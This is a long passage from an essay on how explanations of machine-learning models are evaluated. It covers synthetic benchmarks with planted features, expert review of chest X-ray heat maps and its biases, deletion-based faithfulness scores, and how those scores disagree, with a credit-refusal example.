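−100 sin(2x₁) + 2|x₂| + x₃ + e^(−x₄)

The benchmark counts all four features as relevant in every instance. But x₃ is usually between −2 and 2, while the sine term is larger than 3 in absolute value for about 98% of instances. A model could ignore x₃ and lose hardly any accuracy, and the benchmark would then penalise an explainer for leaving x₃ out.

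Agarwal and colleagues try to rule out such mismatches by making the features independent within each cluster. They state a theorem that any accurate model trained on their data will follow the planted features. Akhavan Rahnama disagrees and points to a cluster in which the horizontal feature supposedly doesn't matter, although the nearest decision boundary separates instances by that feature. This is a good objection because the labelling rule changes from cluster to cluster. An accurate model therefore has to identify an instance's cluster, possibly using a feature that is irrelevant to the labels inside that cluster. Such a feature has the same role as S in the switch rule.

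Suppressor variables cause a different problem because they have no relation to the label by themselves, but a model can use them to remove noise from a feature that is related to it. Suppose the label z is 1 or −1, the first feature is z plus some noise n, and the second feature is only n. Subtracting the second from the first gives z exactly, so a perfect model needs both. If z is 1 and n is 3, the features are 4 and 3, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the vector (4, −3). If n is 100 instead, the vector is (101, −100). According to Clark and colleagues, Wilming and co-workers proved for a two-feature linear model that many popular explainers can give a suppressor arbitrarily high relevance.

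Clark and colleagues consider this an error because they count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label or the tester built it in. That standard suits a doctor who wants to know which measurements indicate a disease. But the model in the example subtracts the second feature, so a vector that gave it zero would misrepresent the calculation. This is again the disagreement between explanations true to the data and explanations true to the model. The disagreement matters for XAI-TRIS because blurring the noise turns background pixels into suppressors. Most explainers scored worse on blurred backgrounds, but if the networks used those pixels to remove noise from the shapes, the scores may have dropped partly because explainers correctly marked the pixels as relevant.

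### Building the model as well as the data

The strongest reply to the blame problem is to set the model's weights by hand, so that no training can produce an unexpected rule. Zhang and colleagues built a convolutional network that finds the most common foreground colour in an image. For each colour, it has detectors that return 1 when the red, green or blue value of a pixel matches exactly and 0 otherwise. It then computes

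C = max(0, I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

which is 1 only if all three match. The network adds up the matches for each colour and turns the totals into probabilities. Every pixel of the target colour therefore counts equally in favour of the answer, and pixels of the other foreground colours count against it. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, so it is roughly the size of a small trained image network.

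A failure on this network disproves the claim that an explainer works on every network of this type, because one counterexample is enough. A pass proves very little. Zhang and colleagues set the pass mark at an F1 score of 0.5, where F1 combines precision and recall, and found:

- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, located the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed when the test ignored signs and failed when it didn't.
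- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an instance, depended on how another program had divided the image into regions. It passed with one such program and failed with another.
- Integrated gradients and hiding patches passed when the replacement colour was the true background, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black.

Replacing pixels with black compares the image with one its makers never intended, so the resulting failure may not come from a fault in the explainers' calculations. But the explanation is just as misleading for a user who doesn't know the right replacement colour.

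In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) chose a trained model whose structure limits what it can use. One part of the model selects some words from a beer review, and the other predicts the rating from those words alone. The unselected words can still influence the selection. For example, the model could select "very" only when "good" comes after it, and predict a high rating from "very" alone. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake.

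To exclude handshakes, they gave the selected words back to the model as a complete review and kept the original review only if the model selected the same words again. In the example, the model would select nothing from "very" alone, so they would discard the review. This check removed between 16% and 72% of reviews, depending on which aspect of the beer the model rated. They then kept only reviews with at least one clearly relevant word, meaning a selected word whose removal moves the prediction by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An explainer makes an error if it ranks a word that contributes nothing above a clearly relevant one. The worst error is to give the top rank to a word that contributes nothing.

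| Reviews with the error | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word contributes nothing: appearance | 4.2% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Top word contributes nothing: aroma | 14.8% | 4.2% | 13.0% |
| Top word contributes nothing: palate | 2.9% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| At least one wrong ranking: appearance | 24.4% | 16.8% | 28.9% |
| At least one wrong ranking: aroma | 32.1% | 13.5% | 31.6% |
| At least one wrong ranking: palate | 13.9% | 9.2% | 29.8% |

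Unlike an average over planted features, this test can show that the vector for a particular review is wrong. It doesn't check the order of the remaining words, so a vector without a detected error may still be wrong. The guarantee also has a small gap, because the check removes all the unselected words at once and could miss two words whose influences on the selection cancel out.

Camburu and colleagues acknowledge a more serious difficulty in applying the test to LIME and SHAP. They imagine a model that returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the output of 0.7 comes from "nice" alone. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because "good" would have mattered if "nice" had been missing. Some of SHAP's apparent errors may therefore be correct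 Shapley values. This doesn't explain L2X's errors, because L2X is designed to select the words the model relied on, and it still did worse than SHAP on every row of the table.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) determine the correct relevance of each component of an instance by changing one component at a time and recording how much the trained model's output falls. They criticise earlier synthetic tabular datasets for treating the same features as relevant for every instance and for deriving those features from the data instead of the model. The first criticism is right about most of the L2X datasets, but they also apply it to OpenXAI, where relevance differs between clusters.

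Researchers remove one part, such as the beak or a wing, from artificial pictures of birds. The training data includes birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble those the model was trained on. In tables, they lower one feature by one of 100 steps, which always gives another permitted value. Each instance gets its own answer, even if the model is inaccurate or uses features its makers didn't intend.

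They tested nine explainers across three types of data. On a table with three features, they scored how closely each explainer's division of relevance matched the measured one, with 1 being a perfect match. Plain gradients scored 0.98, integrated gradients 0.64, SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. But relevance was measured by changing a feature by a hundredth and recording the change in the output, which is almost the definition of a gradient, so plain gradients were bound to score well. Gradients had the same advantage in OpenXAI's tests on logistic regression, where the correct answer was the model's weights. On one credit dataset, gradients agreed completely with the correct top features, while SHAP agreed on 19.5% of them and random numbers on 14.9%. Even correct Shapley values would score lower there, because they aren't the same as the weights.

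Building or measuring the model can solve the blame problem, but an explanation's grade still depends on how relevance is defined, as it did with the switch rule.

### From planted features to natural data

Camburu and colleagues suspect that synthetic tasks are too easy, because models may learn simpler functions on them than real tasks require, and simpler functions are easier to explain. Clark and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a benchmark like theirs is too strict and could lead people to reject an explainer that is good enough for its purpose. Testing the same explainers on natural data can't settle this, because the correct vectors aren't available there. Zhang and colleagues did find similar-looking faults when they applied the explainers to a network trained on ordinary photographs, such as positive and negative relevance side by side on similar pixels of the same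 object, but they note that they couldn't tell which pixels that network had used.

An explainer's results on one type of synthetic data often don't carry over to another. In the tests by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, gradients scored 0.98 on the table but only 0.38 on black-and-white silhouettes of birds. On time series made from the outlines of the same birds, RISE, which hides random parts of the input, scored highest at 0.52, while SHAP scored 0.007, down from 0.60 on the table. Changing the data type reordered the explainers this much even though the scoring method stayed the same, so a ranking from one synthetic benchmark is poor evidence of how explainers would rank on hospital records or loan applications.

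The gap is wider still for large language models. The models in these tests are logistic regressions, small networks, standard image classifiers and recurrent text models. Zhang and colleagues say their work doesn't cover transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, although they expect someone could build one by hand too. A hand-built transformer would give exact answers about a small calculation, but it wouldn't show how well an explainer works on a model with billions of trained weights and features that interact across a long text.

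Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first test an explainer on data close to the real task, by training models that are certain to use a known feature and checking that the explainer finds it. A lender could add an artificial field to old loan applications, scramble the labels as in the bird experiment, and train a model that can only succeed by using the field. If the explainer then misses the field in a third of cases, the lender has good reason not to put its output in refusal letters. If it finds the field every time, the lender has learned only that it works on a different model with one artificial, very strong feature, whereas the model that refused the applicant may combine dozens of weak ones.

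## Expert review and its biases

A hospital can also check explanations by asking its radiologists. They know what a collapsed lung looks like on a chest X-ray, so they can judge whether a heat map highlights a sensible part of the image. Researchers organise this kind of review in four main ways.

The simplest form of expert review is free inspection, in which an expert looks at a few explanations and says whether they make sense. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that researchers can pick flattering examples, and that developers who inspect their own system's explanations are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits existing beliefs. In a rating study, experts score each explanation on fixed scales, such as 1 to 5 for clarity or trust. Both methods measure plausibility, because the expert compares the explanation with an idea of what a good one would look like.

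Experts can also mark the relevant region before they see any explanation, and researchers can then measure how much the explanation overlaps with it. This gives a more precise number, but it still measures plausibility, because the expert marks where the disease is and the model may have used something else. Some versions of this test are also easy to pass. One study covered in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) checked only whether an explanation contained all the evidence that clinicians considered significant, so an explanation that highlighted everything would have passed.

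Asking people to predict the model's output from the explanation comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because the model's output determines whether they were right. For example, a radiologist might see a map that highlights a tube, predict that erasing the tube will lower the probability of disease, and then run the model on the altered image to check. The prediction has to be about something the radiologist couldn't have guessed without the explanation. If the model and the radiologist each read 90% of X-rays correctly and make their mistakes independently, the radiologist can predict the model's yes-or-no answer 82% of the time without an explanation. Researchers therefore need to compare predictions made with and without the explanation.

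This test also depends on the reader's skill. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even perfectly computed Shapley values can leave people guessing about a model's behaviour, so bad predictions don't prove that a vector is wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used language models as the readers. When two of these readers were given the same explanations, built from relevance scores with fixed templates, their predictions matched exactly only 29% to 36% of the time. Exact matches are rare in free text, but the same readers' predictions matched 53% of the time when the explanation was the model's own step-by-step reasoning.

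### When the expert agrees with the map

Most expert reviews rely on an argument like this:

1. The expert knows which part of the X-ray shows the disease.
2. The explanation highlights that part.
3. Therefore, the explanation correctly shows what the model used.

The conclusion follows only if the model used the part that shows the disease, which is what the explanation was supposed to establish.

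In pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. A model trained on those X-rays to detect pneumothorax may learn to rely on the drain.

| What the model uses | Is the map faithful? | What the map highlights | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Yes | Collapsed lung | Looks right |
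| Collapsed lung | No | Shoulder | Looks wrong |
| Chest drain | Yes | Chest drain | Looks wrong |
| Chest drain | No | Collapsed lung | Looks right |

The expert misjudges the map in both drain rows. When the map correctly shows the drain, the expert may blame the explainer for the model's fault. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) comes close to this mistake when it lists highlighted surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts as a weakness of heat maps, although a faithful map must highlight any of these that the model used.

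When a model relies on chest drains but an unfaithful map highlights the lung, the expert approves both the map and the model, which may miss every patient who hasn't yet had a drain. Dembinsky and colleagues consider trusting a flawed model worse than distrusting a good one.

An expert's approval is weak evidence that a map is faithful. Suppose an explainer is faithful for 70% of X-rays and the model uses the lung in 90% of them, whether or not the map is faithful. Faithful maps then look right to the expert 90% of the time. Suppose unfaithful maps look right 60% of the time, because the lungs fill much of the image. The expert's approval then raises the probability that a map is faithful only from 70% to 78%, and 37% of the maps the expert rejects are faithful.

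### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven explainers with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Three others independently outlined the same findings to show how well a human would score.

The researchers used two scores. Intersection over union is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Hit rate is the share of cases in which the highest point of the heat map falls inside the first two radiologists' outline. An image can do well on one score and badly on the other. One heat map for fluid around the lungs had an intersection over union of only 0.078, but its highest point was inside the outline, so it counted as a hit. For another finding, a radiologist's outline had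 an intersection over union of 0.682, but the point the radiologist chose as most representative was outside the first two radiologists' outline, so it counted as a miss.

The best explainer was Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to combine a network's internal feature maps into a coarse heat map. Its hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' on average, and significantly lower for seven of the ten findings. Its overlap was significantly lower for five findings and significantly higher for two. Even the radiologists' average overlap did not exceed 0.72 for any finding.

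The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show how hard these scores are to interpret. The networks detected the devices almost perfectly, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the hit rate was only 0.357. The networks may have recognised something else about patients with such devices, or Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid may have been too coarse to locate a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and rightly conclude that heat maps aren't yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions, though better scores wouldn't have validated those decisions either.

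A map can score well by highlighting a place where the disease usually is. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) moved the boxes that explainers had drawn around findings to fixed or random positions. For an enlarged heart, a fixed box passed a lenient overlap test on every image, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Grad-CAM and a related method reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the network and the overlap measure.

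Qiu also built a new map by multiplying the classifier's map by one from a separate network. That network had never seen disease labels and scored how unusual each patch was compared with 1,000 other X-rays. The new map's boxes passed a similar overlap test for 64% of the radiologists' boxes, compared with 57% for Grad-CAM. But when Qiu hid parts of the image and measured how the classifier's score changed, the new map was the least faithful of the three. This makes sense because half of its information came from a network the classifier didn't use. A developer who chose between these maps by their overlap with radiologists' markings would pick the least faithful one.

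A hospital might still hope that an implausible map will warn it of a wrong prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on 303,768 decisions by each of two networks, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at sites in California and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each map focused on the chest:

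enrichment = share of relevance inside the chest region ÷ share of the image that the region covers

Enrichment is the chest's share of the relevance divided by its share of the image, so if the chest covers half the image and gets 80% of the relevance, enrichment is 1.6. For one of the networks, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong positive findings. At the training hospital, a correct finding had higher enrichment than a wrong one only 48% of the time, which is no better than chance, while the network's own confidence was higher for the correct finding 65% of the time. In Vietnam, the figures were 62% for enrichment and 69% for confidence.

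Enrichment is cruder than a radiologist's judgement, because a map can highlight the chest but not the disease. A careful radiologist might therefore do better. But a faithful map won't always look strange when the model is wrong, because the model can use the right part of a lung and still make the wrong prediction.

### Over-trust and confirmation bias

The radiologists in these comparisons marked the images without seeing a heat map. People who see the explanation first may adjust their judgement to fit it. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted which people in US census data earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, while others used a simpler model whose parts can be plotted directly. The researchers had built six problems into the exercise. In one, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high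 earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

Only four participants noticed a problem with age. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One who saw the jump at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them explanations with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but rated the explanations about as reasonable and the model about as ready for use. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately describe the scores in an explanation of a single prediction, and more than half didn't understand them at all. Radiologists know much more about X-rays than these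 participants knew about incomes in 1994, but they may not understand the scores any better.

In more recent studies, clinicians have judged explanations by their own expectations. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) classed clinicians' comments under "explanation is accurate" when the highlighted words matched what the clinicians expected, so "accurate" meant plausible. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), clinicians rewatched the part of a video that an AI system had marked as high-risk and compared it with their own observations. This comparison may be good medical practice, but it can't show whether the prediction depended on that part. A radiologist in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) said that a heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw", but that confidence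 is justified only if the map is faithful.

Explanations don't necessarily improve decisions either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their diagnostic accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Of the decisions they changed in response to the explanations, 31% were changes for the worse or otherwise incorrect. It's hard to say how much of this is due to confirmation bias. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that there is still little direct evidence on cognitive bias in breast imaging with AI.

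### Disagreement among raters

Experts who rate the same explanation should mostly agree if their ratings measure a property of the explanation. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), seven experts rated explanations of an automatic control system. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.26 for clarity, 0.14 for trust and 0.12 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on accuracy may have been low partly because the panel combined four control engineers with two psychologists and a mathematician.

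*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.06 on a similar measure and attributes it to experts being stricter than other raters. It cites as reassuring that 76% to 78% of ratings were within one point of each other. But on a five-point scale, two people choosing at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, or 78% if they never used the lowest or highest rating.

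Comparing two explanations is easier than scoring one, but experts still disagree. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years' experience chose between pairs of explanations. When two specialists each had a preference about which explanation showed better reasoning, they agreed 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

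*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected 2,004 ratings of explanations that describe how an input would have to change to alter the prediction. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another, but averages over about 24 people were more reliable. A developer can use such averages to compare explainers, but a hospital usually has only one or two radiologists looking at a patient's map. Participants rated each explanation on five scales, but a single factor accounted for 74% of the variation, so they seem to have been rating their general impression.

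High agreement between reviewers doesn't establish faithfulness either. In *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment* (2026), two radiologists, one of them a co-author, judged 100 Grad-CAM maps, and their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that they read the maps in the same way, but two people with similar training can share the same expectations and both be wrong about what the model used.

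### Expert markings as ground truth

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, argue against using expert markings even as a provisional answer key, for two reasons. First, medical researchers often hope that a model will find patterns that experts don't know about. If it does, and the explainer correctly highlights such a pattern, a test based on expert markings will count this as a false alarm. Second, experts may mark something irrelevant because they learned a chance correlation from small earlier studies or mistook a confounder for a sign of disease. An explainer that correctly ignores it then appears to have missed something. Medical opinion also changes. For example, Oliveira and colleagues note that researchers now dispute the role of protein plaques in the brain in causing dementia.

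Researchers added artificial lesions, either round or irregular, to brain scans of healthy adults and trained networks to tell the two shapes apart. Even for scans that the networks classified correctly, individual explanations ranged from very good to very poor.

Their argument is a good reason not to treat expert markings as the correct relevance vector. But planted lesions are an imperfect reference too, because pixels outside them can be suppressors, as in XAI-TRIS. Oliveira and colleagues accept that experiments with expert-annotated data are a valuable complement to artificial data, but don't think they can replace it.

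### What experts can contribute

Experts are most useful when an explanation surprises them. One participant in the survey by Kaur and colleagues looked at the charts and asked, "what the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?", which correctly picked out the altered ages. An expert may also notice artefacts that nobody had thought to plant in a test.

Experts also know what causes what. A radiologist who sees a highlighted tube can recognise it as a chest drain and knows that doctors insert one after diagnosing a pneumothorax. The drain may predict the label well in the hospital's records, but a model that relies on it won't help patients still waiting for a diagnosis.

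This kind of surprise usually deserves more weight than approval, because an unfaithful map is more likely to highlight a lung than a thin tube. But a drain has sharp edges, so a map that only traces outlines, like the edge detectors in the tests with Tetris shapes, could highlight it too. Someone should therefore test the radiologist's suspicion about the model by erasing the drain and running the model again.

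Experts can also judge whether a faithful explanation would be useful to them. Radiologists in the 2026 interviews wanted a system to distinguish a calcified nodule from a soft-tissue mass. A heat map shows only where the finding is, so they couldn't use even a perfectly faithful one to tell the two apart.

### Designs that reduce bias

Researchers can stop raters from favouring a particular explainer by hiding which one produced each explanation. In the study with four specialists, the explanations appeared in random order, and the specialists scored each one's reasoning and practical value before learning its source. They then scored faithfulness with the original analyses open. Because the explanations were texts written from those analyses, the specialists could detect a text that misreported its analysis, but not an analysis that was wrong about the model. Blinding doesn't stop raters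 from preferring explanations that match their expectations.

Mixing decoy maps in with real ones can show how strong that preference is. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists rated the usefulness of 160 maps. Two explainers produced 140 of them, ten were random, and the researchers made the other ten from known outlines of the disease. If the random maps do well in such a test, raters are rewarding any coloured overlay. The maps made from outlines look right but contain no information about the model, so if they get the best ratings, the ratings measure plausibility.

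Recording an expert's opinion before showing the explanation helps to separate the expert's own judgment from the explanation's influence. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), ten radiologists first judged how far a lung cancer had spread. They could revise their answer after seeing an AI recommendation, and again after seeing an explanation, so the researchers could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the explanation.

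Marking regions in advance works similarly, but other information can still influence the radiologists. In one of Qiu's datasets, those who drew the boxes had already seen a keyword naming the finding. Individual habits also affect how radiologists mark regions. When Qiu compared the two groups of radiologists from the study by Saporta and colleagues, one group's outlines typically covered only 68% of the area of the other's, although both had the same instructions. Researchers should therefore have several radiologists mark each image and report how much their markings differ.

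A hospital could combine these precautions with the prediction test. It would show a radiologist either the real map or a decoy, without revealing which, and ask them to predict how the model's output will change if someone erases the highlighted area. It would then erase the area and run the model to check the prediction. If the radiologist predicts no better with real maps than with decoys, the real maps, however convincing, aren't helping the radiologist understand the model.

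## Deleting features and watching the same model

The hospital can also run a deletion test, which needs no planted features and no experts like the radiologist. The test replaces some features of an instance, runs the unchanged model again and measures how much the output changes. If a relevance vector correctly identifies the features that raised the output, removing them should lower it. The test uses the actual model and the instance that someone wants explained.

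Testers usually remove the features in steps:

1. Rank the features by relevance, highest first.
2. Give the top feature, or the top few per cent, a replacement value and record the model's output for the class it originally predicted.
3. Replace the next features in the ranking as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the output against the share of features replaced.

The plot is called a deletion curve. Suppose a model with four features gives a class a probability of 0.9. Deleting the features in the order one explainer ranks them lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Another explainer's order lowers it to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The average heights of the curves, including the starting value, are 0.34 and 0.56, so the first ranking does better because the output fell sooner. Researchers usually report the area under the curve, where lower is better. They may also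 draw an insertion curve, which starts with every feature replaced and restores them in order of relevance, so a larger area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

These areas are hard to compare across instances because a curve that starts at 0.5 usually covers less area than one that starts at 0.95, however good the ranking is. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) therefore compares only detections with similar starting confidence. Explainers can also differ in how much information they remove at the same step. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this in language models by adjusting each score for the expected information loss.

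### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Three common scores turn the same idea into formulas. Let s(x) be the probability the model gives to its original prediction, and let R be the features an explanation selects, such as its top two. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two of the scores for text:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence when the selected features are removed. Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it has only the selected features, so a low value is good, despite the name. It is negative if the model is more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text.

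Both scores depend only on which features the explanation selects. Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, also tests the numbers in the relevance vector φ:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and φ·I is the sum of each feature's relevance times its change. If every feature is 1 and the tester sets some to 0, φ·I is the sum of those features' relevances. If that sum is 3 and the output falls by 5, the squared error is 4. Lower infidelity is better.

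The switch rule shows which explanations do well on the first two scores. Its output equals A when S is 1 and B when S is 0. In the input being explained, all three features are 1. As before, the tester treats each deleted feature as a coin flip and averages over the outcomes.

| Selected pair | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| S and A | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| A and B | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
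| S and B | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

A program that applies the rule reads only S and A. Deleting those two leaves B at 1, and the average output is 0.75. Deleting A and B instead lowers the average to 0.5, so comprehensiveness ranks A and B above the pair the program read. Both pairs have a sufficiency score of 0, the best possible here because the output can't exceed 1, so sufficiency doesn't distinguish them.

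Deletion curves have the same bias on this instance. Deleting features in the Shapley order A, B, S drops the output from 1 to 0.5, where it stays, for an average of 0.625. Deleting them in the order the program uses them (S, A, then the unused B) gives outputs of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, for an average of 0.81. The test correctly measures the effect of removing these features, but a tester who took its score as a measure of what the program read would penalise the right answer for its higher average.

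### A diagnosis that experts could not check

Deletion tests are most useful where nobody knows what a good explanation should look like. In *Interpretation of microbiota-based diagnostics by explaining individual classifier decisions*, Eck, Zintgraf and colleagues (2017) studied gut bacteria from 112 children, half of them healthy and half with inflammatory bowel disease. Each sample had 1,199 features recording the abundance of DNA fragments whose lengths distinguish bacterial species. The researchers trained four classifiers: a linear support vector machine, a random forest, logistic regression and a method that compares each sample with the average of each class. The classifiers were 78% to 81% accurate, better than human experts.

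The researchers had first tried their explainer on an easier task, telling skin samples from gut samples, where they could check whether it treated known skin bacteria as evidence for skin. They couldn't do this for bowel disease because findings about which species matter are inconsistent, so they needed a test that didn't depend on knowing the biology.

Their explainer averages out one feature at a time, using its values elsewhere in the dataset. To test the relevance vectors, they sorted each sample's features in ascending order, from the strongest evidence against the predicted class to the strongest evidence for it. They then averaged out more and more features in that order. If the vectors were good, the classifier's confidence should:

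- rise at first, as evidence against the prediction disappears
- stay level while features with relevance near zero disappear
- fall once the features supporting the prediction start to go, ending at 0.5, because the two classes are the same size

The curves had this shape for all four classifiers. Only a few features were very relevant, and removing the many in the middle changed almost nothing. Near the end of each curve, the classifier has only the top-ranked features left, so this part of the test resembles a test of sufficiency. Confidence was still high at that point, which is decent evidence that a few bacteria were enough to support a typical prediction.

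The explainer and the test both average features out. The explainer puts a feature at the bottom of the ranking because averaging it out raised the classifier's confidence, so the curve was almost bound to rise at the first step. The test adds new information only about removing many features together, which the explainer had not measured. The curve would end near 0.5 for any ranking, because by then no information is left.

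Eck and colleagues also averaged each classifier's curve over all the samples. If the confidence rose by 0.1 for 100 children and fell by 0.1 for the other 12, the average would still rise by about 0.08. Yet they propose using the vectors for individual patients. One child's highest entries were the presence of *Escherichia coli* and the absence of *Alistipes finegoldii*, and the researchers suggest that a specialist might advise eliminating *E. coli* or supplementing *Alistipes* species. The average curve doesn't show whether that child's vector was right. The child's own curve would be better evidence, and the researchers had to compute it to get the average.

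### When the scores disagree

A clinic that looked at one child's curve would still have to choose a score for the explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. Its example has four features, all equal to 1, and a model output of 20. Dividing everything by 20 turns the output into a probability without changing any ranking. Setting a single feature to 0 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature.

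| Relevance vector | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each vector does best on one measure. The first matches the effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero when the random changes remove one feature at a time. But features 1 and 2 alone give a model score of only 1, so this vector has the worst sufficiency of the three. The model is also ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

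Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices behind every score of this kind: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response to each, and how to combine the results. They describe eight existing scores in terms of these choices. Comprehensiveness uses one altered input, with the selected features removed, and counts a fall in the output as favourable. One common score based on the deletion curve also counts a fall as favourable, but averages over several steps of the ranking. Infidelity uses random changes and counts a small prediction error as favourable.

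They argue that no score is correct for every purpose, because a list of important features can mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. This is convincing and fits the switch rule, but it also lets developers choose whichever score makes their explainer look best. An auditor should therefore require them to name the score and explain their choice before they run the test.

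The main case is a refused credit application. American lenders must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, using Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of features, and listing the groups with the largest shares.

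Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter giving the applicant the two largest contributions would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed items. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

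The two scores also rank the reasons for this letter differently. On the log-odds scale, missed payments and credit history have a higher comprehensiveness than missed payments and inquiries, 7 compared with 5.5. But missed payments and inquiries are better on sufficiency, with a loss of 4 instead of 6.5, because a short credit history has no effect without high credit use. A letter meant to help applicants improve their chances should probably follow comprehensiveness here, while one meant to show that the stated reasons were enough for a refusal should follow sufficiency.

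Shanklin and colleagues don't settle how the letter should treat such interactions. Removing one feature at a time doesn't always work, because if either of two problems would trigger the same penalty alone, it attributes the penalty to neither. They are firmer about the reference profile, which they think should be close to the approval threshold because the letter has to explain why this applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses one well above the middle of the range.

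### Inputs unlike the training data

All these scores depend on the model's response to an altered input. If someone covers a chest drain with a grey rectangle, the network may never have seen an X-ray like it. This difference between training and test inputs is called distribution shift, and it is the main objection to deletion tests. The output may fall because the drain is gone or because the rectangle itself disrupts the prediction. Hooker and colleagues responded by retraining the model on altered images. Many testers still use a fixed colour, as in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), which replaces deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images.

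Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They say the cause of the fall is clear for a single trained model, since replacing the features changed the output. Asking what would have happened if the model had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

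Their own argument is that people take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on an unfamiliar input, the output also depends on accidents such as the random initial weights. Their example is a model that classifies the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the tester replaces the word with a mask symbol. Every relevance score then depends on the model's response to a symbol that never appeared in training.

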